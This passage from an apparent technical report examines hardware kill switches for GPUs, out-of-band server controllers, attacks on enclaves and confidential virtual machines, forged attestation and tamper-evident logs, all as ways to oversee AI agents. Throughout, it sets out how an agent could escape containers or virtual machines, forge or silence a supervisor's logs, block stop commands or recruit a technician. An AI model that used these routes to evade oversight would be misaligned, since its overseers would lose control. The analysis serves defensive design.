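Guillotine's control wires lead to the model cores, which are ordinary processors, although GPUs do most of a model's calculation. The supervisor can refuse to give a GPU more work, but Mickens and colleagues describe no equivalent wires for interrupting a calculation that is already running on one. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a senior thesis at Princeton University, designed a circuit for stopping the GPU itself. It works like this:

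1. A trusted monitor outside the GPU prepares a 64-byte trigger. A standard cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305, encrypts it and adds an authentication tag.
2. Software writes the trigger to the GPU's memory.
3. The circuit watches data on its way from the cache to memory. When the trigger passes, the circuit checks the tag with a secret key stored on the chip.
4. It checks the trigger's counter to rule out a replay.
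5. It disables the GPU's calculations or slows them down.

Neither the operating system nor the model can detect the circuit's monitoring, and no software setting turns it off. Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, which engineers use to simulate and manufacture chips. He added it to two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and Vortex, and confirmed that it accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and switched the GPU's state correctly. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be about a microsecond at the 1.41 GHz of Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU. The cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

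Those figures suggest that cost is no obstacle. Getting the trigger to the circuit is much harder, because the circuit reacts only to what passes on the memory bus. On a normal server, the host's driver copies data to the GPU, and programs running on the GPU write the rest. An adversary that controls this software can keep the trigger from reaching the circuit by not writing it, though it cannot forge one.

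Forzani hid the trigger in ordinary sentences. The message is encoded in the sentences' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. Recovering it takes a full run of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so a simple filter on the host could not recognise it. But Forzani found that statistical tests could flag the sentences as unusual, and that the decoding program leaves a different pattern of activity on the GPU from normal use. An adversary that controlled the host could also refuse to run that program, without needing to find a trigger. Hiding the message therefore makes selective blocking harder but does not guarantee delivery.

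Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, acknowledge that a model or a hostile person may intercept or block an external trigger, so they require the trigger's whole path to be as well protected as the circuit. A separate wire from a management controller to the GPU could meet that requirement by bypassing the host's software. Another option would be for the chip itself to detect misbehaviour, but they note that this depends on progress in understanding what happens inside models.

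The operator would also need to know what a second trigger does. If each valid trigger switches the GPU between running and stopped, an engineer who gets no receipt and sends a new command could restart the GPU by mistake. Separate "stop" and "resume" messages would avoid this. The circuit also relies on a shared key, which an attacker might extract from the chip.

Simulation can show that the circuit's logic is right, but not how a manufactured chip behaves when someone disturbs its voltage or fires a laser at it to cause errors. Commercial GPUs are also more complicated than the two test designs. The A100 that Ma and Forzani modelled divides its main cache into 40 banks, so a circuit there might have to monitor many data streams at once. If a cache holds data back before writing it to memory, it could also delay the trigger. A commercial version would also have to withstand programs that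 write false triggers to keep the circuit busy. Only a test in a data centre would show whether the provider's software responded to the stopped GPU by moving its work to another one, as it would after an ordinary fault.

### Slowing a model down

Stopping a whole GPU interrupts everyone who is using it, so Ma and Forzani examined circuits that would slow AI work while leaving other programs mostly unaffected. In a detailed simulation of an A100, they reduced one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level or made it respond eight times more slowly. A language model first reads the whole prompt and then produces its answer token by token, and these two phases responded very differently to these changes.

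| Resource restricted | Loss of speed when reading the prompt | Loss of speed when producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the main cache | 80% | 3% |
| Response delay of the main cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of replies from the main cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

An effective brake would therefore need at least two of these controls. Each required roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer, a tiny addition to a GPU. In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) had already written one of the four controls in a hardware description language.

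The controls took effect quickly. The slowest, cache capacity, took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach a steady speed, because old data stayed in the cache until new data replaced it. Ma and Forzani give this as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at 1.41 GHz take about 57 microseconds, though either would be fast enough for human purposes.

An 80% loss of speed makes an hour's work take five hours, which could give overseers time to investigate. However, a provider that spread the agent's requests over more GPUs would unintentionally undo the restriction. The restriction is also less selective than a cloud provider would want. Ma and Forzani found that it slowed language models much more than most of the six other kinds of program they tested, such as scientific calculations, but if one GPU serves many customers with the same model, it slows all of them equally.

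### Chips that need permission to run

The expiring licences proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoid the delivery problem, because a chip stops when its licence runs out. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls an essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data, and works only while it has an allowance from a recent licence. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a large GPU.

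Each block checks licences with a public key built into its wiring, so unlike Forzani's circuit it holds no secret key for an attacker to extract. However, the blocks are slow to stop a chip, because the proposal suggests licences that last for days to keep chips running through network failures. The allowance also counts operations rather than time, so a chip running at a tenth of its usual speed could stretch one day's allowance over ten. This delay is tolerable when the threat is the theft of ten thousand chips, the proposal's main concern, but the design would not help an engineer who has seconds to save her last backup. Like Guillotine, the design exists only on paper.

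### Controllers already in data centres

Cloud providers can already put some oversight on separate hardware without new chips. Most servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small computer on the main circuit board with its own processor, memory and software. Technicians use it to restart or repair a server remotely, even when the server is off. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, fits its servers with *Nitro cards*, which take over networking, storage and parts of the system's control from the main processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites them as an example of network cards that serve as a security boundary between virtual machines. A *data processing unit*, such as Nvidia's BlueField, is a network card with general-purpose processor cores and its own operating system. Many equipment racks also have power outlets that an operator can turn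 on or off over a network.

| Controller | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller | Temperatures, power use, hardware faults and often the screen | The whole server | The circuit board, the power supply, usually a data link and sometimes the network port |
| AWS Nitro cards | Network traffic and requests to the storage they provide | Network and storage access, and virtual machines with the hypervisor's help | The server's internal data bus and power |
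| Data processing unit | Network traffic, and storage traffic if the operator sends it through the card | The traffic that passes through it | The internal data bus, power and the main network connection |
| Switched power outlet | The electric current | Everything plugged into it | The power supply only |

A network card is the most precise of these tools for the backup example. If the backups are in a cloud storage service, the card can block the server's connection to that service and leave everything else running. It can also identify which service the script contacts and measure how much data passes, but it probably cannot distinguish a deletion from a harmless query because the script encrypts its requests. Airlock's supervisor can monitor more because it makes the connection itself and supplies the real access key.

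Storage traffic leaves a similar gap because a card that provides a virtual disk handles numbered blocks of data rather than files. Deleting a large backup may therefore look like a few small changes to the disk's index. A supervisor on the card would have to reconstruct the files from the blocks, much as an introspecting monitor reconstructs processes from memory. Abdollahi and colleagues would avoid this by putting Airlock's whole supervisor, including its file server, on such a card. Cards also miss data that GPUs exchange over direct links.

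A data processing unit is separate from the server that hosts it only if the operator configures it that way. In some modes, an administrator on the server can reconfigure the card or replace its software, so an attacker who gains administrator access to the server can also take over the card. Nvidia provides a restricted mode that prevents this. Many baseboard management controllers also accept requests from the server they manage. This is convenient for technicians, but it gives software on the server a way to reach a controller that is supposed to be isolated from it.

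Switched power has the simplest path to the server, since no data passes along it. Servers often have two power supplies on different outlets, so the operator must switch off both, and some servers start up again as soon as the power returns. Cutting the power also stops everything on the machine, so if several customers share it, they all lose their work. For this reason, the engineer could not expect direct access to the outlets or any of the other controllers on a rented server. Her stop command would go to the provider's console, and the provider's software would determine how to carry it out.

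According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each Nvidia GPU also reportedly has between 10 and 40 small control cores, and the system processor built from some of them can access everything in the GPU. A manufacturer could perhaps add a stop function to this processor by changing its software, without designing a new chip. But the processor takes its instructions from the host's driver, so the stop command would need another route.

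### When the controller is the weak point

A baseboard management controller can damage a server, as well as stop it, regardless of the server's operating system. In June 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used brand of management-controller software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Eclypsium, the security company that had disclosed the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that no baseboard management controller had appeared on the list before.

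The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that attackers needed no password or account, and that these controllers have full access to the server's resources while running outside the control of its operating system. Security software on the server therefore offers little protection. Some controllers were reachable from the public internet. Operators can prevent this by keeping them on a separate network.

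Repair was slow. The flaw became public on 11 March 2025, and CISA listed it 106 days later, on 25 June. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* describes companies that were still waiting for complete updates then. AMI supplies its software to server manufacturers, so each manufacturer has to release a correction before a data centre can install it. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or, if none was available, stop using the product. If the controller is built into the main circuit board, stopping its use may mean retiring the server.

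A provider may rely on the same controller to stop an AI agent, so the case bears on oversight even though none of these accounts involves one. An intruder who controls it could make it ignore a stop command or turn the server back on afterwards. The same software also runs on many machines, so one flaw could disable the stop path across a whole fleet at once. A shared cause of this kind had the largest effect on the result of the calculation for two stop paths.

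The controller's separation still helps because an agent confined to its virtual machine has no direct access to the controller. But the provider has to maintain that separation. It can block every route from customers' servers to the management network, disable the controller's link to the host where technicians can work without it, and use attestation to check the controller's software. It can also protect the power outlets with a separate login, so that an intruder who takes over the management controllers does not also control the outlets. The provider can then use the current drawn from an outlet to check the controller's reports independently, because a server that is really off draws very little.

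## Security research that broke enclaves and virtual machine boundaries

Airlock and Omega rely on the processor to protect the supervisor's memory from the agent and, more ambitiously, from the host. In years of testing, researchers have broken this protection many times on commercial processors. An overseer can most usefully sort these attacks by where the attacker has to be. An AI agent already runs programs inside a virtual machine, so it could try an attack that starts there. To use an attack that starts in the host's software, it would first have to escape its virtual machine. Other attacks need a device in the server's memory slots, which a person would have to install.

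### What enclave makers promise

Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent protect whole virtual machines. The makers promise that other software cannot read the protected memory or alter what the protected software does, and that attestation reports accurately describe what the machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that the processor encrypts a guest's memory with keys the hypervisor never holds and uses hardware checks to detect tampering.

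A host can starve a supervisor of processor time or drop its messages without breaking any of these promises. The makers also exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware.

The exclusion of physical attacks became more important when enclaves moved from PCs to servers. SGX on PCs protected at most 512 MB of memory and could detect someone replacing current data with an older copy. Servers needed up to 1 TB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server versions gave up guarantees of memory integrity and protection against such replays. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

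### Attacks from inside a guest machine

*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, sorts escapes from a virtual machine by what the attacker reaches: the hypervisor, the host's operating system or another guest. It calls the hypervisor a single point of failure, because one escape can expose every virtual machine on the computer. Some attacks only read memory across the boundary, without escaping the virtual machine.

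Foreshadow-NG, which Intel and academic researchers disclosed in 2018, belongs to this milder group. On affected Intel processors, one virtual machine could read data from others on the same cloud server. Intel issued updates to its microcode, the low-level software inside the processor, and hypervisor developers changed their programs. Intel later corrected the flaw in the hardware of newer processors.

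In 2025, VMScape, from ETH Zurich, similarly let a guest read secrets from the hypervisor software of an unmodified host. Linux Journal's *VMScape* lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and some older Intel ones as affected when they run the widely used KVM and QEMU software in its default configuration. The attacker needs only a virtual machine on such a server. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack reads 32 bytes a second and takes about 18 minutes to obtain a disk encryption key. At that speed an attacker would get less than 3 MB a day, which is enough to steal keys but far too little to copy a large model. Linux developers released patches, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing mitigations on its processors can address the problem.

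A later flaw in KVM limited attackers far less than VMScape did. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a guest to read 127 GB of memory from a host at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. Reading that much at VMScape's speed would have taken about 126 years. The flaw affects AMD hosts that allow nested virtualization, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their own. A provider whose customers don't need this feature can reduce its exposure by turning it off.

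Full escapes also happen outside laboratories. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in VMware's hypervisors that together let the administrator of a guest virtual machine take over the host, and it had evidence that attackers were already using them.

An agent with a command line already has the access these attacks start from. If the supervisor runs in the host's software, as in the introspection designs, an agent that could read the host's memory might find the key that signs log entries. It could then forge entries in the supervisor's name if it also had a way to deliver them. It might also find the key that authenticates stop and resume commands, if the console and switch share one instead of using digital signatures.

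Moving the supervisor into a confidential virtual machine should help considerably against a guest that can read the host's memory. The host can read the confidential machine's memory only in encrypted form, so the guest would also get only encrypted data. The agent would then have to get into the host and break the enclave from there.

### Attacks from a hostile host

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, that misused interrupts. A hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to its guests, which act on them. A hostile hypervisor could send unexpected interrupts to change what software inside a confidential virtual machine did, and even get past login checks. Heckler affected both TDX and SEV-SNP, while WeSee affected only SEV-SNP. Neither needed special equipment. The fix was a change to the guest's Linux kernel, so the company would have to install it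 in the supervisor's virtual machine, and updating the provider's hardware would not be enough.

StackWarp also broke the guarantee that protected code runs unaltered. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a host could use it to run malicious code inside confidential virtual machines on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. According to CISPA, the German research centre where the discoverers work, the attacker does this without reading the protected machine's data in plaintext. That does little to protect oversight, because even if its data stays secret, a supervisor can leave deletions out of its log when somebody else controls its execution.

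AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, 4.6 out of 10, and has released microcode updates. The score is moderate partly because the attacker must already have administrator rights on the host. That makes sense for ordinary servers, but a confidential virtual machine is designed to resist an attacker with those rights. A company choosing which updates to install on a supervisor's server should therefore not rely on the score alone.

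*SKYFALL*, a page by the researchers who found another flaw in AMD processors, describes how privileged software on the host could recover data from a confidential virtual machine. The attack relied partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws.

Attackers who control the host have also defeated attestation. AMD processors contain a separate secure processor, which sets up the protection at start-up and signs the attestation reports. ETH Zurich's Fabricked attack, disclosed in April 2026, interfered with that set-up. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave a hostile host read and write access to confidential memory, let it forge attestation reports, and worked every time. AMD responded with firmware updates. *Mior* (2026) then achieved the same result through another weakness in how the chip's internal network routes data. The project's website lists four attacks of this type,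 which suggests a design problem that AMD will not fix by correcting one fault at a time. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior requires control of both the server's hypervisor and its start-up firmware.

### A forged report can claim the latest update

An attestation report normally includes the version of the secure processor's firmware, so that an overseer can reject a server with known flaws. AMD tried to make this version number impossible to fake, even for someone who had broken into an old version. Each chip contains a secret *root seed*. In simplified form, with *H* for a hash function that nobody can run backwards, firmware of version *v* receives

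seed(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to the root seed,

and the signing key comes from this value. Version 20 therefore receives the root seed after 235 hashes, and version 24 receives it after 231. Version 24 can compute version 20's seed by hashing four more times, but version 20 would have to undo four hashes to impersonate version 24.

This works as long as the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Anyone who has a chip's root seed can sign reports in that chip's name for any firmware version, including one released to correct the flaw, so the overseer can't rely on a new version number as evidence that the chip was fixed. For this generation, the safest response is probably to stop accepting reports from chips that an adversary may have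 controlled.

The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. Shen and Qin replaced the firmware through the server's baseboard management controller, so a flaw in one of those controllers could also put attestation at risk.

An AI agent could use such an attack only after taking over the host and, in some cases, the firmware too. Fabricked, Mior and the attack on Milan also depend on what happens while the server starts. A restart interrupts the agent's own virtual machine and any heartbeats from the server, so overseers have a chance to notice it. An unexplained restart is a good reason to examine the machine by some means other than its attestation report.

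Most of these recent results involve AMD, but that does not show that its competitors are safer. A timeline of enclave flaws on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX. Arm's short record is even weaker evidence of safety, because researchers had no commercial processor to attack when Airlock appeared.

### Attacks with physical access

Researchers once put the cost of monitoring a server's memory at about $170,000. Recent attacks cost far less. They use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with British colleagues, puts the cost of that attack at less than 50 euros. Keysight, a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both Battering RAM and WireTap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts, excluding labour.

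| Attack | Approximate cost of equipment | Products affected | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Secret memory and unaltered execution |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Secret memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Secret memory, including Intel attestation keys |
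| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Unaltered memory, and on TDX secret memory and attestation too |

Chuang and colleagues monitored DDR5, the successor to DDR4 server memory, with second-hand equipment that they consider within a hobbyist's reach. Some people had hoped that DDR5's higher speed would make it too difficult to monitor cheaply. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

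Much of the weakness comes from the way servers encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor cannot check whether the value it reads is the latest one written. DDRop exploits this by dropping some writes, so that the processor reads the old value as if it were current. In principle, a supervisor could record that the engineer had withdrawn permission and later read back that the agent may run. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test a supervisor. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's technology as more limited than on TDX.

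Besides physical access, the DDRop attacker needs control of the host's software, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating system kernel. But an attacker can fit the DDRop device in minutes, and everything after that happens in software.

No update fixes these flaws. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic.

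### How a false supervisor could pass inspection

Stolen data is a serious loss for most users of enclaves, but a stolen attestation key is worse for an overseer, because she relies on attestation to know that she is dealing with her own supervisor software.

If the company's supervisor runs in a confidential virtual machine on the rented server, the engineer's console checks the signature, fingerprint and one-time value in its attestation report before trusting it. The report usually also authenticates a public key, which the console uses to secure the connection. An attacker with a leaked attestation key can use an ordinary computer with no enclave to sign a report that passes every check. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key can masquerade as genuine SGX hardware.

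The engineer would then have an encrypted connection to a false supervisor, whose log would show nothing unusual. When she pressed stop, she would receive a properly signed receipt, but the script would keep deleting backups. If the company releases its storage access key once attestation succeeds, the attacker would get that too. Renewing permits only while complete logs arrive would not help either, because the false supervisor can supply logs that look complete.

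The log and the stop button therefore fail at the same time, and the engineer sees nothing wrong. If an attacker has only read the supervisor's memory, both keep working until the attacker finds a use for what it has learned.

An attacker with a leaked key, such as one from an unrelated server, can deceive the company's console only if the console connects to the wrong machine. A hostile host can arrange this, as can anyone who controls the network between the console and the host.

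The danger also depends on which chips the console accepts. *Foreshadow*, the researchers' page about the original 2018 attack on SGX, warned that one compromised machine could erode trust in all SGX machines, because SGX's privacy features hid which machine had signed a report. If the console accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker can buy one and extract its key without going near the company's server.

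The most direct remedy is to accept attestation reports only from particular chips in known, guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend this, and report that several blockchain services are introducing it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in an identified data centre, and *TEE Anchor* has organisations endorse machines they know. These methods stop attackers from using keys extracted from servers that aren't on the list. They do much less against an attacker who already controls a listed server, because the forged report then comes from an approved chip in an approved building. The organisation that keeps the list also becomes part of the trusted computing base, although enclaves were supposed to reduce the need to trust organisations.

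The company could also give the supervisor its own private key during initial setup, while it still has good reason to trust the server, and require that key as well as a valid report. An attacker would then have to break into that particular machine, since a key from another chip would not be enough. The company would need a careful procedure for replacing a failed server, because the new one would not have the old key.

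### Confidential computing on graphics processors

A supervisor that controls an agent's files and network may still need to know what happens on the GPU that runs the model. Nvidia has offered a confidential mode since the H100. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its communication with a confidential virtual machine and blocks the host from reading the model or its data in GPU memory. On the H100, that memory is in the same package as the processor, so an interposer made for memory slots would not fit.

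The GPU signs its own attestation report, which shows that it is a genuine Nvidia product in confidential mode. But an overseer receives this report from the virtual machine that uses the GPU. To know that the model she supervises runs on that GPU, she has to trust the virtual machine, and her evidence about the virtual machine comes from Intel or AMD.

Chuang and colleagues showed that forging the processor's attestation can defeat GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They used forged TDX reports to present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. An overseer who relied on the same evidence could believe that a model was running under supervision on one GPU when it was running somewhere else.

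Most GPU work runs in containers without the confidential mode, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives those containers access to the GPU. In September 2024, Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the toolkit with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious container could use it to take over the host operating system. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in early 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a different flaw in the toolkit with the same score and a similar effect. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it.

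These flaws are more relevant to an AI agent than most of the attacks on enclaves. The attacker needs no equipment and no rights on the host, only the ability to start a container from an image it has prepared, and coding agents often build and start containers. After escaping its container, an agent could alter the logs of a supervisor running in a neighbouring container, or stop it. If the containers are inside a virtual machine and the supervisor is outside, the agent would still have to get out of the virtual machine to do this.

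Isolation between programs on one GPU is also imperfect. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used a program running on a shared Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, to cause errors in its memory. By changing a single bit, they reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to less than 1%. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which uses some memory and slows the GPU a little. If a company uses a second model to judge an agent's actions, running that model on the same GPU as the agent could expose it to this kind of damage. If the damage made it approve or reject actions at random, the company might find that harder to notice than a crash.

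### What the vendors' replies are worth to an overseer

Vendors have generally patched flaws that software or firmware can fix. The overseer's difficulty is confirming that the provider has installed the patch. Attestation normally confirms this, but it is unreliable when the flaw lets an attacker forge the attestation report.

Some leaks remain the customer's responsibility. Replying to *SNPeek*, a toolkit that measures what a hostile hypervisor can learn from a confidential virtual machine's behaviour, AMD said that all the techniques fell into categories it already knew about. That may be accurate, but it leaves the people who write the supervisor to prevent these leaks. If the time a check takes depends on which rule the agent has triggered, a host that colludes with the agent could learn the rules by timing the checks.

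The vendors reply that their threat models exclude physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves its earlier position unchanged, and both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines.

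For a company supervising a coding agent on a reputable provider's server, the vendors' position is more reasonable than it sounds. The provider's staff probably have no wish to sabotage the log, and the agent cannot open a server, though it could act through someone who can. An agent that had compromised the host would already meet the software condition for these attacks, and would need one person to fit a device for a few minutes. A forged maintenance request might be enough, since a technician who routinely replaces memory modules has little reason to question one more replacement. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list contractors and tampering during delivery as possible routes. No published case appears to involve an AI agent doing this. Still, the provider could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server that runs a supervisor, at little expense.

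An outside inspector monitoring an AI developer in the developer's own data centre is in a much worse position, because the developer controls the hosts, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes over an attack. Attestation on the processors now on sale gives the inspector little assurance unless someone independent also guards the machines.

Enclaves still offer some protection against an agent despite these attacks. Without an enclave, an agent that takes over the host can immediately read and rewrite the supervisor. If the server has an enclave and current updates, the agent needs to exploit another flaw, and several of the known flaws also require control of the firmware or physical access to the server.

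| Attacker's position | Could an AI agent be there? | Property lost | Monitoring channel | Command channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest that can read the host's memory | Yes, from its own virtual machine | Secrecy of the host and of ordinary guests | The agent may forge log entries if it obtains the signing key and can deliver them | The agent may forge commands if the switch shares a secret key |
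| A container that can take over the operating system beneath it | Yes, if it may start containers | The boundary between containers | The agent can alter or silence a supervisor on the same system | A stop carried out by that system may fail, but the host can still suspend the virtual machine |
| A hostile host, with the enclave intact | Only after escaping, or with an accomplice | None that the makers promise | The host can delay or drop logs and alerts | The host can delay or drop commands |
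| A hostile host that can read the enclave | As above | Secret memory | The host may learn the supervisor's rules and keys | The host may forge receipts, and commands if the supervisor holds a shared key |
| A hostile host that can alter the enclave's execution | As above | Unaltered execution | A genuine supervisor may record false or incomplete entries | The supervisor may ignore a command and confirm it anyway |
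| A hostile host that can forge attestation | As above, sometimes with control of the firmware | Truthful attestation | A false supervisor can supply the whole log | A false supervisor can accept a stop command and leave the agent running |
| A person with an interposer, together with a hostile host | Only through a person who fits the device | Any of the three promises, depending on the product | Any of the effects above, with no update to repair the flaw | Any of the effects above, with no update to repair the flaw |

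## Proofs and tests on logs kept inside and outside the AI system

An attacker who takes over a supervisor can put anything in its log from then on, but earlier entries may still be good evidence. A *tamper-evident log* lets a reader detect later changes to those entries. Engineers have known how to build one since the 1990s. AI agents add a difficulty because the program that writes the log is often part of the system under investigation.

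### Four log entries

Suppose the log in the backup example has four entries:

1. The agent started the clean-up script.
2. The script deleted a backup from March.
3. The script deleted last night's backup.
4. The script ended.

In a *hash chain*, the logging program computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each entry together with the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3), h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4).

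If someone changes "last night's" to "January's" in entry 3, the entry no longer matches h₃. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, also numbers the entries so its verifier can tell a missing entry from an altered one. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can change entry 3, recompute h₃ and h₄, and leave a chain that verifies.

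Signing each hash with a private key prevents an attacker from changing log entries and recomputing their hashes, unless the attacker has the key. The key is usually kept on the machine that writes the log, so an intruder on that machine gets access to both.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protected the older entries even from an intruder who captures the machine. Their method uses *forward-secure* keys, which change after every entry. In simplified form:

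1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, K₁.
2. The logging machine uses K₁ to compute a tag for entry 1, much as the engineer's console does for a stop command.
3. It computes K₂ = H(K₁) and erases K₁.
4. It repeats this for each entry, so after entry 4 it holds only K₅.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds K₅ cannot recover K₃ and forge a new entry 3, but can still write false entries from number 5 onwards. In a 2006 message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey cautioned that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. The trusted machine also has to guard K₁, because anyone who steals it can compute all the later keys. Digital signatures can remove that weakness, and *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents a version that lets anyone check the log.

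A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes differently. If m₁ to m₄ are the hashes of the four entries taken separately, then

m₁₂ = H(m₁, m₂), m₃₄ = H(m₃, m₄), root = H(m₁₂, m₃₄).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, m₄ and m₁₂, and the checker computes the root from them. The operator does not have to disclose the other entries, and the proof needs only 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. With a chain, the checker would have to work through every later entry. Certificate Transparency, a public log of websites' security certificates, uses a Merkle tree.

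The table assumes that an intruder takes over the logging machine just after entry 4. The last column also assumes that someone elsewhere already holds h₄ or the root.

| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Signed chain | Forward-secure keys | Latest hash or root held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder changes entry 3 only | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The intruder deletes entry 3 only | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
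| The intruder changes entry 3 and recomputes the rest | Missed | Detected only if the key is safe | Detected | Detected |
| The intruder removes entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the log should have continued | Detected |
| The logging program never writes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The logging program writes a false entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Forward-secure keys partly protect against removal of the last entry. If an intruder deletes entry 4, entries 1 to 3 still verify, so the log could pass for one that ended early. But the machine has erased K₄, so the intruder cannot replace entry 4 or continue the log without leaving a gap.

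The outside copy helps only if the intruder cannot reach it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's trust domain still requires people to trust the operator. The outside service could also show the engineer one version of the log and an auditor another. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, addresses this by having independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

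### Integrity and completeness

Nothing in the table detects when the logging program itself writes a false entry or omits one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a non-goal because its guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder.

Zhao proves that cryptography on the agent's own log cannot close this gap. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent may have sent only emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, or it may also have sent *c* without approval and left it out of its log. The auditor receives the same log with the same valid signatures in both cases.

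An auditor's rule, *f*, turns the records *R* into a verdict, *f*(*R*). Since *R* is the same in both histories, so is the verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable". Depositing hashes of the log with an outsider does not change this, because leaving out *c* alters neither the entries nor their hashes.

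To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have been different if the agent had sent *c*. The mail gateway's delivery log is such evidence, as long as no email can bypass the gateway. Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence, because one proven violation is enough no matter how many other records are missing.

The proof is short and hard to dispute given its assumptions, but the assumptions are more open to question. Zhao assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. A buggy gateway would break the first assumption, and software that invents log entries would break the second. But invented entries would only give the auditor another reason to want a second record.

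### A confirmation is not a grant

Zhao applies the argument to an invented law-firm case. A document agent may read the files for one matter and email them to people outside the firm. The firm says a person approves every external email. That statement is too vague to check, so Zhao first specifies the policy and its version, the period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

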